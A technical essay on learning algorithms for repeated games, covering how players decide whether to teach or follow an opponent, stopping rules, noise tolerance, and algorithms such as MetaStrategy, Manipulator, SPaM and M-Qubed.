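A generous strategy instead uses the payoff for mutual cooperation as its baseline and enforces $3-\pi_X=\chi(3-\pi_Y)$. With $\chi=2$, if Y's average falls half a point short of 3, X's falls a full point short. Both get 3 if Y cooperates fully. Y still has an incentive to cooperate, as under extortion, but X now takes the larger share of any shortfall. X can also fix Y's payoff at a constant, but this can't teach Y anything because Y gets the same payoff whatever it does.

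Tit-for-tat belongs to this family, with $\chi=1$. The opponent gains a lead of 5 points when it defects alone and loses that lead when tit-for-tat defects alone. Since tit-for-tat copies each defection one round later, the opponent can never be more than 5 points ahead, which makes no difference to the average score per round over an endless match.

If the match may end after any round, however, a constant defector keeps an advantage over tit-for-tat from the first round. With probability $\delta$ of another round, this advantage is worth $5(1-\delta)$ in average payoff, or half a point when $\delta=0.9$. Dimou and McAvoy prove that no strategy can guarantee exactly equal payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with discounting, so this weakness isn't specific to tit-for-tat. Other payoff relations remain enforceable if $\delta$ is high enough, and Dimou and McAvoy give a formula for the minimum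 $\delta$.

They also show that a longer memory doesn't give a player more control. If any strategy, however complex, can enforce a relation, so can one that uses only the opponent's last move and the probabilities with which the player chose its own last move. Such a strategy needs just two ways of mixing its moves, one that tends to push the result above the target and one that tends to push it below. After each round, it shifts the balance between them to correct the error. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a given relation is enforceable and, if so, construct the strategy.

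The guarantee fixes only the relation between the payoffs, not how high they are. An extortioner with $\chi=3$ gets 1 against a constant defector, the same as if it had never tried to teach. When two such extortioners meet, each enforces a gain over 1 that is three times the other's, and both conditions can hold only if both players get 1.

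## How does a player decide that teaching has failed?

A teacher can end up punishing an opponent who never changes until the match ends, so it needs a stopping rule. The rule sets how long to teach, what payoff counts as success, and what to play if that payoff doesn't come. The usual design teaches first and switches later, and its main versions differ in what evidence triggers the switch.

### Three requirements

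*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) sets out what a player facing an unknown opponent should achieve. Earlier computer scientists had asked that a learner settle on a fixed way of playing. Powers and Shoham objected that this constrains a player's moves, when its payoff is what matters. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 0 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Two players who take turns defecting average 2.5 each, more than any fixed way of playing could guarantee them.

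They proposed three requirements on the average payoff instead. Choose two small numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. After some number of rounds $T_0$, each of these must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- *Targeted optimality*: against any opponent from a class named in advance, the player averages within $\epsilon$ of what the best response would earn.
- *Compatibility*: against a copy of itself, it averages within $\epsilon$ of its payoff in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates.
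- *Safety*: against anyone at all, it averages within $\epsilon$ of its security level.

$T_0$ must grow at most polynomially in $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the game, which rules out algorithms that do well only in the limit.

Compatibility requires less than its name suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a strategy that always defects satisfy it, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. In Chicken, two copies also satisfy it if one always gives way to the other, because no other equilibrium is better for both players.

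### MetaStrategy

Powers and Shoham then built an algorithm, MetaStrategy, to meet these requirements when the target class is stationary opponents. A stationary opponent chooses its moves with the same probabilities in every round.

MetaStrategy opens with BullyMixed, a version of Bully that can randomise. The earlier game with Up and Down shows why randomising can help. The opponent gets 2 points for Right against Up, 1 for Left against Down, and 0 otherwise, so it prefers Right as long as the first player chooses Up more than a third of the time. Bully plays Up in every round and gets 3 points each time. BullyMixed plays Up just over a third of the time, which is still enough to make the opponent choose Right. It averages about 3.67 points, because Down gives it one point more than Up.

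The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Play BullyMixed for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Continue for a second fixed period. Whenever the recent average is clearly below what BullyMixed should earn, drop BullyMixed with some probability $p$ and play the best response to the opponent's moves so far.
3. At the end of that period, compare the opponent's mix of moves in the opening rounds with its mix in the latest rounds. If they nearly match, treat the opponent as stationary and settle on the best response to its record.
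4. If they don't match but BullyMixed is still in use and earning its target, keep it.
5. In all other cases, play the best response to the opponent's recent moves, updated every round.
6. From then on, whenever the average falls clearly below the security level, play the maximin strategy for a while. This is the strategy that guarantees the security level.

The random element in step 2 matters when two copies of the strategy play each other. In Chicken, both begin by defecting and get 0. If both gave up after the same number of failures, they would switch together and might keep doing so. With a small $p$, one copy will probably give way well before the other, which then earns 4 and has no reason to stop defecting.

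Powers and Shoham proved that MetaStrategy meets all three requirements for stationary opponents, with $T_0$ proportional to $(b/\epsilon)^3/\delta$, where $b$ is the largest difference between payoffs in the game. Halving the permitted shortfall $\epsilon$ therefore makes the guarantee take eight times as long to take effect.

MetaStrategy does not teach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because BullyMixed, like Bully, defects in every round there. Tit-for-tat responds by defecting in every round after the first, so MetaStrategy treats it as a stationary defector. MetaStrategy then settles on defection and earns 1 per round, when cooperating with tit-for-tat would have earned it 3.

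The stationarity test can also misclassify a quick learner as an opponent who doesn't learn. In the game with Up and Down, a follower that learns to play Right within a few rounds will have nearly the same record early and late. MetaStrategy then switches to Down, the best response to Right, which would yield 4 if the follower kept playing Right. The follower instead adapts by moving to Left, which leaves MetaStrategy with 2 where BullyMixed had been getting 3.67. MetaStrategy's security level is also 2, so the check in step 6 doesn't help.

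### Yielding to a Bully

To test MetaStrategy, Powers and Shoham ran a tournament on games from GAMUT, a program that generates examples of many well-known kinds of game. The entrants were MetaStrategy, six learning algorithms and four players with fixed strategies. Each entrant played every other entrant and a copy of itself for 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted.

The learners all did about equally well against the fixed players, and BullyMixed did well against the learners. MetaStrategy did well against both groups and earned the highest average against every opponent except itself. When each strategy played a copy of itself, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a variant of Q-learning, and the two Bullies finished near the bottom.

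The exception arose because BullyMixed earned more from MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy earned from its own copies. MetaStrategy always yields to BullyMixed by design, because BullyMixed is a stationary opponent and targeted optimality requires the best response to it. With the Chicken payoffs above, MetaStrategy gets 1 a round and BullyMixed gets 4.

The scoring also leaves out any losses MetaStrategy took in the opening while identifying its opponent, because they fell within the 180,000 rounds that didn't count.

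### Opponents with a memory

The following year, Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* widened the target class to opponents whose moves depend on the last $k$ rounds, such as tit-for-tat ($k=1$). Their new algorithm, Manipulator, keeps MetaStrategy's plan but replaces both the teacher and the follower.

The new follower counts how often the opponent makes each move after each possible history of $k$ rounds. It uses these counts to find the repeating cycle of its own moves that would earn the highest payoff. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, that cycle is steady cooperation, so Manipulator can learn to cooperate with an opponent that MetaStrategy could only defect against.

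The new teacher is a version of Godfather that forgives after one round. As the three-move game showed, an opponent can sometimes profit by deviating, taking one round of punishment and then returning to the target move. Powers and Shoham prevent this by letting the teacher mix its moves and choosing a mixture and a target move for the opponent that make such a deviation unprofitable. Because this Godfather needs to remember only one round, it falls within Manipulator's own target class. So when two copies of Manipulator meet and one gives up teaching, that copy can learn the best response to the other.

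These gains come with a much longer period of exploration. Manipulator has to see how the opponent behaves after every possible history, so early in the match it must use all its moves some of the time. The training period depends on

$$\frac{|A|^k}{\lambda},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible outcomes of one round and $\lambda$ is the smallest probability with which the opponent makes any of its moves. ($\lambda$ counts as 1 if the opponent reacts only to Manipulator's moves.) In a game with two moves each, a memory of five rounds allows 1,024 histories and a memory of ten allows more than a million, far more than there were rounds in the tournament. Powers and Shoham also had to redefine the best response as the best that is still available after exploring, since a single experimental defection ends cooperation with the grim trigger for good.

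Powers and Shoham ran another GAMUT tournament with the same match length and scoring. Manipulator had the best results in nearly every type of game and the highest payoff when playing against itself. It beat MetaStrategy in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where repetition allows better equilibria than a single round. But plain Godfather did better than Manipulator in the prisoner's dilemma and in Hawk and Dove, a relative of Chicken. Powers and Shoham attribute this to Godfather sending a clearer message, because it doesn't explore, and waiting longer for the opponent to adapt. This persistence hurt Godfather in games where a player has to adapt to the opponent.

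Manipulator did much worse in games of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a teacher has nothing to offer the opponent. It also needs both players' payoffs from the start and must observe every move the opponent makes.

In *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (2007), Powers, Shoham and Vu later recast the design as separate modules for teaching, learning, coordination with copies of the same algorithm, and security, and extended it to games with more than two players. They reasoned that no player can learn to play well against every possible opponent, so a player has to guess what kind of opponent it faces and protect itself in case the guess is wrong. According to *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010), Powers, Shoham and Vu's algorithm for opponents with memory, PCM(A), was the only one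 then known to meet all three requirements against such opponents in any repeated game.

### A simple lesson and a deadline

Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, proposed a simpler design. They wanted to define teaching and following in a way that specifies when a player should switch between them. Under their criterion, a player specifies one class of opponents to teach and another to follow. It teaches first, then switches to following if its average payoff falls too far below what teaching should earn. Its teaching strategy must also work against its own following strategy, and vice versa, so that two copies of the player do well together when one teaches and the other follows.

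Their algorithm repeats a single move, chosen much as Bully would choose it. They argue that this simplicity helps because almost any learner can work out the best reply to a fixed move, whereas fewer opponents would learn from a subtler strategy. If teaching fails, the algorithm switches permanently to AWESOME, an earlier method that learns the best response to a stationary opponent and reaches an equilibrium against a copy of itself.

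The deadline depends on how much each player loses when the opponent replies wrongly. Let $\kappa$ be the opponent's loss from a wrong reply divided by the teacher's loss from the same reply. For the teacher to get within $\epsilon$ of its target, the opponent must get within $\kappa\epsilon$ of its own best payoff, so a smaller $\kappa$ means the teacher has to wait longer. In Powers and Shoham's Chicken, a wrong reply loses the opponent 1 and the teacher 4, so $\kappa$ is a quarter. A teacher who wants to average at least 3.9, which is within 0.1 of its target of 4, must wait until the opponent is within 0.025 of its best payoff, which means at most one wrong reply in forty.

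The algorithm also needs an estimate of how fast the opponent learns, which the match doesn't provide. Knobbout and Vreeswijk acknowledge that if the estimate is too optimistic, the teacher will abandon a slow learner too early. They describe $\delta$ as a "measure of stubbornness" because a smaller value makes the teacher persist longer before concluding that the opponent can't be taught.

Once the deadline has passed, the algorithm keeps teaching for as long as its average stays near the target. This average covers the whole match, so the test becomes less sensitive as the match goes on. If an opponent in Chicken has given way for 1,000 rounds, 26 rounds of defection bring the teacher's average below 3.9. If the opponent has given way for 100,000 rounds, the same drop takes more than 2,500 rounds of defection. MetaStrategy avoids this problem during its trial by using only recent rounds.

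Like MetaStrategy, this algorithm teaches defection in the prisoner's dilemma. It is also unsuitable for matching pennies, where the opponent can exploit any move that a player repeats. Knobbout and Vreeswijk thought any usable strategy should be safe, but they left safety out of their criterion. They also ran no tournament.

### The price of a failed lesson

A player's loss from trying to teach an opponent who won't learn depends mostly on the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Godfather strategy loses only one point in total to a permanent defector, so it doesn't need a stopping rule to limit its losses.

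In Chicken, a player loses points in every round in which it punishes. Suppose it tries Bully for 200 rounds against an opponent that also plays Bully. With Powers and Shoham's payoffs, it gets 0 in each round instead of the 1 it would get by giving way, a loss of 200 points. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, the loss is 0.02 a round, so the trial is compatible with safety for any $\epsilon$ of 0.02 or more. Averaged over 1,000 rounds, the loss is 0.2 a round.

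A player can use the same figures to decide whether a trial is worth making. Let the trial take $n$ of the $T$ rounds and cost $d$ a round whether or not it works. If it works, it adds $g$ a round for the rest of the match. With probability $s$ of success, the trial pays on average when

$$s\,g\,(T-n)>n\,d.$$

In the Chicken example, success raises the payoff from 1 to 4, so $g=3$ and $d=1$. With 10,000 rounds to play, a 200-round trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 0.7%, so in a match this long a selfish player should try to teach almost any opponent. With only 400 rounds, the chance has to be above a third.

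### Slow learners

The same inequality favours long trials in long matches, but the player usually doesn't know $s$ or how $s$ grows with $n$. Powers and Shoham describe an opponent that illustrates the difficulty. It always defects after the other player defects. After a round in which only the other player cooperated, it cooperates with a small probability. After a round in which both cooperated, it cooperates again.

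Suppose that small probability is 1%. A player can get this opponent to cooperate by cooperating through about 100 rounds of defection, losing a point in each. Mutual cooperation then recovers the loss within 50 rounds, since it earns 3 points per round instead of 1. But a player who gives up after 50 rounds will quit before the opponent relents about 60% of the time, and one who holds out for 300 rounds will still quit too early about 5% of the time. Until it relents, the opponent looks the same as a permanent defector. Tit-for-tat would never reveal the difference, because it stops cooperating as soon as the opponent defects.

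No fixed deadline for giving up on teaching suits both this opponent and a true permanent defector, so a player who sets one must guess which of the two it is more likely to meet.

### Accidents that look like defections

A player may also give up on an opponent who meant to cooperate all along. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move has a 10% chance of being reversed, and neither player can tell when this happens. Over 200 rounds, a player has two accidents in a row at least once in 84% of matches, three in a row in 16%, and four in a row in just under 2%. A teacher who gave up after two unexplained defections in a row would wrongly abandon most cooperative partners.

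Au and Nau's program, DBS, waits to see whether unexpected behaviour continues. It starts by assuming that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, then learns what the opponent does after each combination of the two players' last moves. If the reply is always the same, DBS treats it as a rule. When the opponent breaks a rule, DBS plays for a few rounds as if the rule still held, and discards it only if the violations persist. DBS loses a few points by waiting when the opponent really has changed. Au and Nau thought this loss was worthwhile because, in their experience, cooperation was hard to restore once both players had begun to defect.

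DBS came third out of 165 programs in the noisy section of a 2005 tournament. The two programs that beat it each had a team of other programs sacrificing points to raise its score. DBS depends on opponents behaving predictably, because an opponent that randomizes its moves follows few firm rules that it could break.

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, give a formula for how many defections a player should put down to accident. Suppose the player looks at $h$ rounds at a time, accidents happen with probability $\epsilon$, and an opponent who means to cooperate in one round still means to in the next with probability $p$. The largest number of defections that chance explains better than hostility is

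$$k^*=\left\lfloor\frac12\left(h+\frac{\ln\left(p^h/(1-p^h)\right)}{\ln\left((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\right)}\right)\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With 10% noise, $p=0.95$ and windows of five rounds, the player should forgive two defections and treat three as hostile. The formula compares steady cooperation with steady hostility, so an opponent who cheats only occasionally could stay under the limit.

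Mahadew and Shock built a learning program that reasons about intentions in this way and compared it with one that took every move at face value. Over 5,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, the program that allowed for accidents cooperated more and earned more, though the advantage disappeared when noise reached 25%. When it played a copy of itself, it did better at 5% noise, but cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15%. Each copy took some of the other's accidents for hostility and retaliated, which confirmed the other's suspicions. A player expects hostility before seeing any moves once $p^h$ falls below one half, which happens when $p$ drops below about 0.87 for windows of five rounds. The face-value program declined gradually over the same range of noise and scored higher than the program that allowed for accidents at 15%.

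### Statistical tests for a broken agreement

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, apply established statistical methods for controlling false alarms to repeated games. Their players agree beforehand how often each will make each move, but they can see only the moves, not the probabilities behind them. A player that promised to choose between two moves by tossing a coin, for example, may have picked the same one three times in a row by cheating or by chance. The players cooperate until a test gives enough evidence against someone, then switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Capitaine and colleagues compare this with drug testing in sport, where officials check whether an athlete's measurements over time fit natural variation.

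An ordinary test with a 5% error rate won't do, because a player who repeats it after every round will sooner or later accuse an honest partner. Capitaine and colleagues instead keep a running score for each player:

$$E_t=\prod_{s=0}^{t}\frac{\hat w_s(A_s)}{w(A_s)}.$$

Here $A_s$ is the player's move in round $s$, $w$ is the probability with which the player agreed to make that move, and $\hat w_s$ is an estimate of the move's probability based on the player's earlier moves. If the player is honest, the score has no tendency to rise, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches a given height. With $N$ players and a threshold of $N/\gamma$, the probability that any honest player is ever punished in an endless match is at most $\gamma$.

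If two players have each promised to choose their moves by tossing a coin, and $\gamma$ is 5%, the threshold is 40. A player that makes the same move every time has a score of $2^n/(n+1)$ after $n$ rounds, which passes 40 in the ninth round. If it makes that move 60% of the time, its score typically takes around 300 rounds to pass 40. The general bound on the expected delay also grows steeply as the deviation gets smaller.

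Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain, because a player who defects can profit until the test detects the defection. If detection takes $\tau$ rounds, the patience condition applies to $\delta^\tau$ instead of $\delta$, where $\delta$ is again the chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the grim trigger needs a $\delta$ of at least one half. If it took 100 rounds to notice a defection, it would need a $\delta$ of at least about 0.993.

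Capitaine and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently patient players, this strategy is close to a Nash equilibrium and gives everyone nearly the agreed payoff. But the proof covers only cheats who choose one new set of probabilities and stick to it. The score uses every round since the start, so a player with a long clean record could deviate for some time before the score indicated cheating.

Their other test handles any pattern of cheating. It divides the match into batches of equal length, compares each player's frequencies with the agreement at the end of each batch, and then starts afresh, so a good early record can't hide later cheating. The strategy is also close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the players have almost no reason to depart from it at any point they are likely to reach. However, an honest player could look guilty in each new batch, and if the agreed strategies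 involve chance and the threshold isn't too loose, wrongful punishment is certain to happen eventually. It tends to come late enough to do little harm to the average payoff.

The proof needs extremely long batches. For two players with two moves each and a tolerance of a tenth of the payoff range, Capitaine and colleagues' formula requires more than 1.1 million rounds per batch and a $\delta$ so close to 1 that the match has an expected length of at least 178 million rounds. Both versions assume that the players agreed on the target and the test before they began, and neither ever forgives. Like the grim trigger, they therefore suit only opponents who know the rules in advance.

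## Can a player teach and follow at the same time?

A player that teaches first and follows later has only one role at a time. While teaching, it treats every departure from its target as an offence, even when the opponent is only punishing the player's own mistake. Crandall and Goodrich designed their algorithm SPaM, short for "Social and Payoff Maximizing", to weigh both roles in every round. SPaM aims for the pair or cycle of moves with the highest product of the two players' gains over their security levels. If the target is a cycle, SPaM waits at each step until both players have made the moves that are due, so that they stay in sync.

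### Two scores for every move

SPaM gives each move a teacher score $T$, which estimates how well the move encourages the opponent to play its part in the target, and a follower score $F$, which estimates how much the move will pay. A move is acceptable if its teacher score is zero or more. If no move qualifies, SPaM accepts the one with the highest teacher score. It then plays:

- with probability $1-\eta$, the acceptable move with the highest follower score;
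- with probability $\rho\eta$, the move with the highest follower score, acceptable or not;
- with probability $(1-\rho)\eta$, a move chosen at random.

Crandall and Goodrich set $\eta$ to 0.1 and $\rho$ to 0.8, so these probabilities were 90%, 8% and 2%.

The follower score comes from a variant of fictitious play, a method that assumes the opponent will keep making each move as often as it has so far. The variant keeps a separate record of the opponent's moves for each outcome of the previous round and looks one round further ahead.

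The teacher score depends on the opponent's guilt, which is the profit it has made by deviating and has not yet lost again through punishment. If the opponent has no guilt, SPaM's part in the target scores 1 and every other move scores −1. If it has some guilt $G$, the score of move $a$ is

$$T(a)=c-U(a)-\min(G,\,c-v).$$

Here $c$ is the opponent's payoff from the target, $U(a)$ is the payoff SPaM expects it to get if SPaM plays $a$, and $v$ is its security level. A punishment is therefore acceptable if it takes away either all of the opponent's guilt or as much as SPaM can be sure of taking in one round. When several moves punish enough, SPaM uses the follower score to choose the one that lowers its own payoff least, whereas Godfather always uses the harshest.

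In a game of pure conflict, SPaM gives every move a teacher score of 1 and simply follows. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, usually only one of the two moves is acceptable, so the follower score has little effect on the choice. SPaM can still respond to an opponent's teaching in such a game because it also tracks its own guilt.

### The guilt account

Both players start with no guilt. After each round, SPaM updates each player's account according to one of six cases:

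| Guilt before the round | What the player did | Guilt after the round |
|---|---|---|
| None | Played its part in the target | None |
| None | Deviated while the other player was guilty | None, since it had a right to punish |
| None | Deviated while the other player had no guilt | Its profit over the target payoff, plus a small amount $\epsilon$; none if it lost by deviating |
| Some | Played its part, and so did the other player | None |
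| Some | Played its part, but the other player didn't | Old guilt plus its payoff minus its target payoff; none if the result is zero or less |
| Some | Deviated again | The same sum, but never less than $\epsilon$ |

The extra $\epsilon$ ensures that a player loses more from the punishment than it gained by deviating. The last case prevents a player from waiting out its punishment by defecting. The fourth case grants an amnesty when both players have just cooperated, because if SPaM then resumed an old punishment, a learner might conclude that it was being punished for cooperating. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that this amnesty might make deviating profitable in a few games.

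Here are six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with $\epsilon=0.1$. The opponent defects twice, then gives in and cooperates. In round 4, SPaM defects by accident, and the opponent retaliates once.

| Round | SPaM | Opponent | Payoffs (SPaM, opponent) | SPaM's guilt | Opponent's guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
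| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent's defection in round 1 earns it 2 points more than the target would have, so its guilt is 2.1. In round 2, SPaM can be sure of taking away only $3-1=2$ points. If the opponent defects again, SPaM's defection holds it to 1 and has a teacher score of $3-1-2=0$, which is just acceptable. The opponent does defect again, which reduces its guilt by 2, but the last 0.1 remains until it cooperates in round 3. Over these three rounds it averages 2 points instead of the 3 it could have had.

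SPaM's accident in round 4 gives it the same guilt of 2.1. The opponent's defection in round 5 therefore counts as justified and adds nothing to the opponent's guilt. SPaM cooperates, receives a payoff of 0, and clears its own guilt, since $2.1+0-3$ is below zero. After such an accident, two tit-for-tat players would have kept taking turns punishing each other. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list this kind of contrition among three known remedies for accidents. The others are leaving some defections unpunished and using Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move after a low payoff.

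Measuring guilt by profit can also make punishment unnecessary. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. A player who deviates alone from a coordinated outcome loses points, and so incurs no guilt. According to Crandall and Goodrich, the strategies from Littman and Stone's equilibrium algorithm punish for three rounds in this game, while SPaM typically doesn't punish but sometimes does so for one or two rounds.

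### Tests against three kinds of partner

Crandall and Goodrich matched SPaM against a copy of itself, their variant of fictitious play, and WoLF-PHC, a learner that gradually shifts its probabilities towards moves with higher payoffs and adjusts faster when it is doing badly. In every match, 5% of the intended moves were reversed. They averaged each result over 50 trials.

SPaM earned nearly 3 a round with all three partners in the prisoner's dilemma. It earned nearly 4 in a version of Chicken that paid each player 4 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 2. With each partner in both games, SPaM earned more than fictitious play or WoLF-PHC did.

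Teaching worked less well in a third game, called the "tricky game". Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| Row player's move | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| b | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the target outcome, the row player plays a and the column player plays b, for payoffs of 3 and 2. The column player can gain a point by switching to a. The row player punishes this by switching to b, but a column player that has returned to b still gets 1, only one point below its target payoff. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the deviation creates guilt of 1.1 and one round of punishment reduces it to 0.1, so SPaM has to punish for a second round. One round is enough in the other two games, because an opponent that returns to cooperation loses 3 points in that round in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Chicken.

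The learners based their choices only on the outcome of the previous round. If a column player deviated and then returned to b, it would see only that it had played b when the second punishment arrived, and it would record b as earning 1. Crandall (2005) judged in *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* that payoffs would have been higher if all the players had used longer histories. SPaM still earned more than the other two algorithms with every partner, whether it was the row or column player.

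Teaching can also take hundreds of rounds. In *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, Crandall and Goodrich tested an earlier SPaM that used a different teacher score and had no guilt account. The game was a prisoner's dilemma played on a grid, where defecting meant heading for the shortest route and shutting the other player out of it. Two copies of SPaM settled on cooperation after 84 rounds on average, but SPaM and a fictitious-play learner took 731. Two fictitious-play learners settled on mutual defection after 261 rounds.

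### Opponents that SPaM cannot teach

SPaM never stops trying to teach, so it does badly against opponents whose behaviour is fixed. In the Chicken game above, a permanent defector's guilt never falls to zero, so SPaM punishes it in at least 90% of rounds and gets 0 each time. It cooperates in about 9% of rounds and, without accidents, averages about 0.18 per round, while always cooperating would guarantee it 2. Against a permanent cooperator, SPaM misses the extra point it could get by defecting.

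Crandall and Goodrich suggested raising $\eta$ when an opponent doesn't respond, which would make SPaM follow more often. They hadn't found a way to do this without earning less from opponents that learn slowly, and a stopping rule has the same difficulty.

SPaM must also know both players' payoffs and see every move. Even then, if two outcomes tie for the highest product of gains, two copies of SPaM may aim for different ones. SPaM cannot learn to accept a different but similarly fair proposal. For example, if the opponent chose its target by the egalitarian rule, the two targets could differ in a lopsided game. Each player might then punish the other for sticking to its own target.

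### Compromise without seeing the opponent's payoffs

In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) considered a player that sees its opponent's moves but not its opponent's payoffs. Such a player can't tell what kind of game it is in. Suppose one of its moves gives it 0.3 or 1, depending on the opponent's reply, and the other gives it 0 or 0.7. These payoffs could come from a game of pure conflict, a game in which both players want the same outcome, or a prisoner's dilemma.

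SPaM's target and guilt account are useless here. M-Qubed, Crandall and Goodrich's algorithm for this case, plans no punishments. It combines best response with optimism and caution. Optimism leads it to try risky moves that might start a profitable pattern, and caution limits what it can lose by trying them.

The best-response part is a form of Q-learning. M-Qubed estimates the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of each move $a$ after each outcome $s$ of the previous round. When a move earns $r$ and leads to a new outcome $s'$, it updates the estimate by

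$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ the weight of future payoffs. $V(s')$ is the average value of the moves available after $s'$, weighted by how likely M-Qubed is to choose each one. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest value instead, and in Crandall and Goodrich's tests this gave less accurate estimates, which an opponent could exploit more often. M-Qubed plays the move with the highest value unless even that promises less than its security level. In that case, it plays its maximin strategy.

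M-Qubed starts optimistically, setting every estimate to the highest possible value. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, this is $1/(1-0.95)=20$. The first moves it tries are likely to return less than that, so their estimates fall and other moves look better. In Crandall and Goodrich's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, so steady cooperation can support an estimate of 12 and steady defection only 4. When two copies play each other, their estimates are therefore likely to fall to a level that cooperation can support well before they reach one that defection can.

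Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners that remember one round can move from constant defection to Pavlov if their starting values are optimistic enough. In this game, Pavlov means cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the last round. The learners keep defecting until their estimate of the value of defection falls below their initial, untested estimate for cooperation.

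The theorem requires the discount factor to exceed the extra payoff from defecting alone instead of cooperating mutually, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is $2/2=1$, so no discount factor is high enough. This is because Pavlov punishes for only one round. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, the ratio would be one half. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no random exploration, the theorem would then also require the starting value of cooperating to be between 10 and about 19.5 after mutual defection, and between about 19.5 and 30 after mutual cooperation.

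The two players in Bertrand and colleagues' analysis also share a single table of values, so their preferred actions change at the same time. Copies of M-Qubed learn separately and start from the highest possible values, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### A limit on total losses

Optimism is expensive if the opponent never cooperates. M-Qubed therefore keeps a running total of how far its payoffs have fallen short of its security level $v$:

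$$L_t=\max\left(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{t}(v-r_k)\right),$$

where $r_k$ is its payoff in round $k$. If $L_t$ ever reaches a preset tolerance $L^{\text{tol}}$, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy for the rest of the match. Its expected total loss can therefore never exceed $L^{\text{tol}}+v$. Divided by a growing number of rounds, this shrinks to nothing, so M-Qubed's long-run average is at least its security level against any opponent.

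The tolerance for total losses grew out of a simpler rule in the first version of M-Qubed, which Crandall and Goodrich (2005) describe in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*. The cautious part of that algorithm played the maximin strategy whenever its average payoff so far was below the security level. A single bad opening round is enough to trigger this rule. Crandall and Goodrich worried that the rule would react too slowly, keeping the maximin strategy after better options had appeared or responding late to exploitation, so they mixed it with a rule based on the estimated values. A tolerance for total losses instead lets the player lose a limited amount while attempting cooperation. S++, a later algorithm, uses both this kind of limit and the guilt account.

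Crandall and Goodrich set a generous budget of between 200 and 400 points for a game where each player has two moves to choose from and the highest payoff in any round was 1. Over their usual match of 300,000 rounds, 400 points is just over a thousandth of a point per round, but over 1,000 rounds it is 0.4 points per round. M-Qubed sets its learning rate so that its optimism should run out at about the same time as its budget.

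M-Qubed also played rock-paper-scissors against a "seer" that knew the probabilities of M-Qubed's next move. M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first and took about 3,500 rounds to reach its security level of 0.5. A version without the loss limit stayed below that level for the whole match. Ordinary learners were much less dangerous and often couldn't exploit even a version with no maximin strategy.

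Because M-Qubed switches permanently once it reaches the limit, an unlucky run of experiments could leave it playing its maximin strategy against a fixed opponent when another move would have a higher payoff. A higher limit makes this less likely but allows greater losses.

### How well M-Qubed compromises

Crandall and Goodrich first tested M-Qubed against copies of itself in ten games. In nine of them, it came close to the payoffs of the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the highest product of gains. The exception was a game in which the players had to take turns receiving the only positive payoff. They learned to do this consistently only when their memory was longer than one round. Without optimistic starting values, M-Qubed did significantly worse across the ten games.

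They then ran tournaments with 16 other learning algorithms. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff over twelve well-known games, 0.616 against 0.600 for the runner-up. It also led in randomly generated games of conflicting interest, with 0.828 against 0.805.

Despite these averages, cooperation often failed. M-Qubed won the prisoner's dilemma tournament with an average payoff of only 0.301, much closer to the 0.2 for mutual defection than to the 0.6 for mutual cooperation. Crandall observed that in some games M-Qubed struggled to offer and accept compromises with other kinds of learner, and contrasted it with SPaM, which can use the opponent's payoffs.

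M-Qubed did worst in games that reward stubbornness. It came eighth in Chicken, tenth in the battle of the sexes, and eleventh in a coordination game where each player preferred a different outcome. Crandall and Goodrich attributed the last two results to rivals that kept playing the move with their own highest payoff. The loss limit doesn't prevent this, because a player that gives in to a bully may still earn its security level or more. None of the algorithms tested used its opponent's payoffs, so these results don't show how M-Qubed would do against Godfather or Manipulator.

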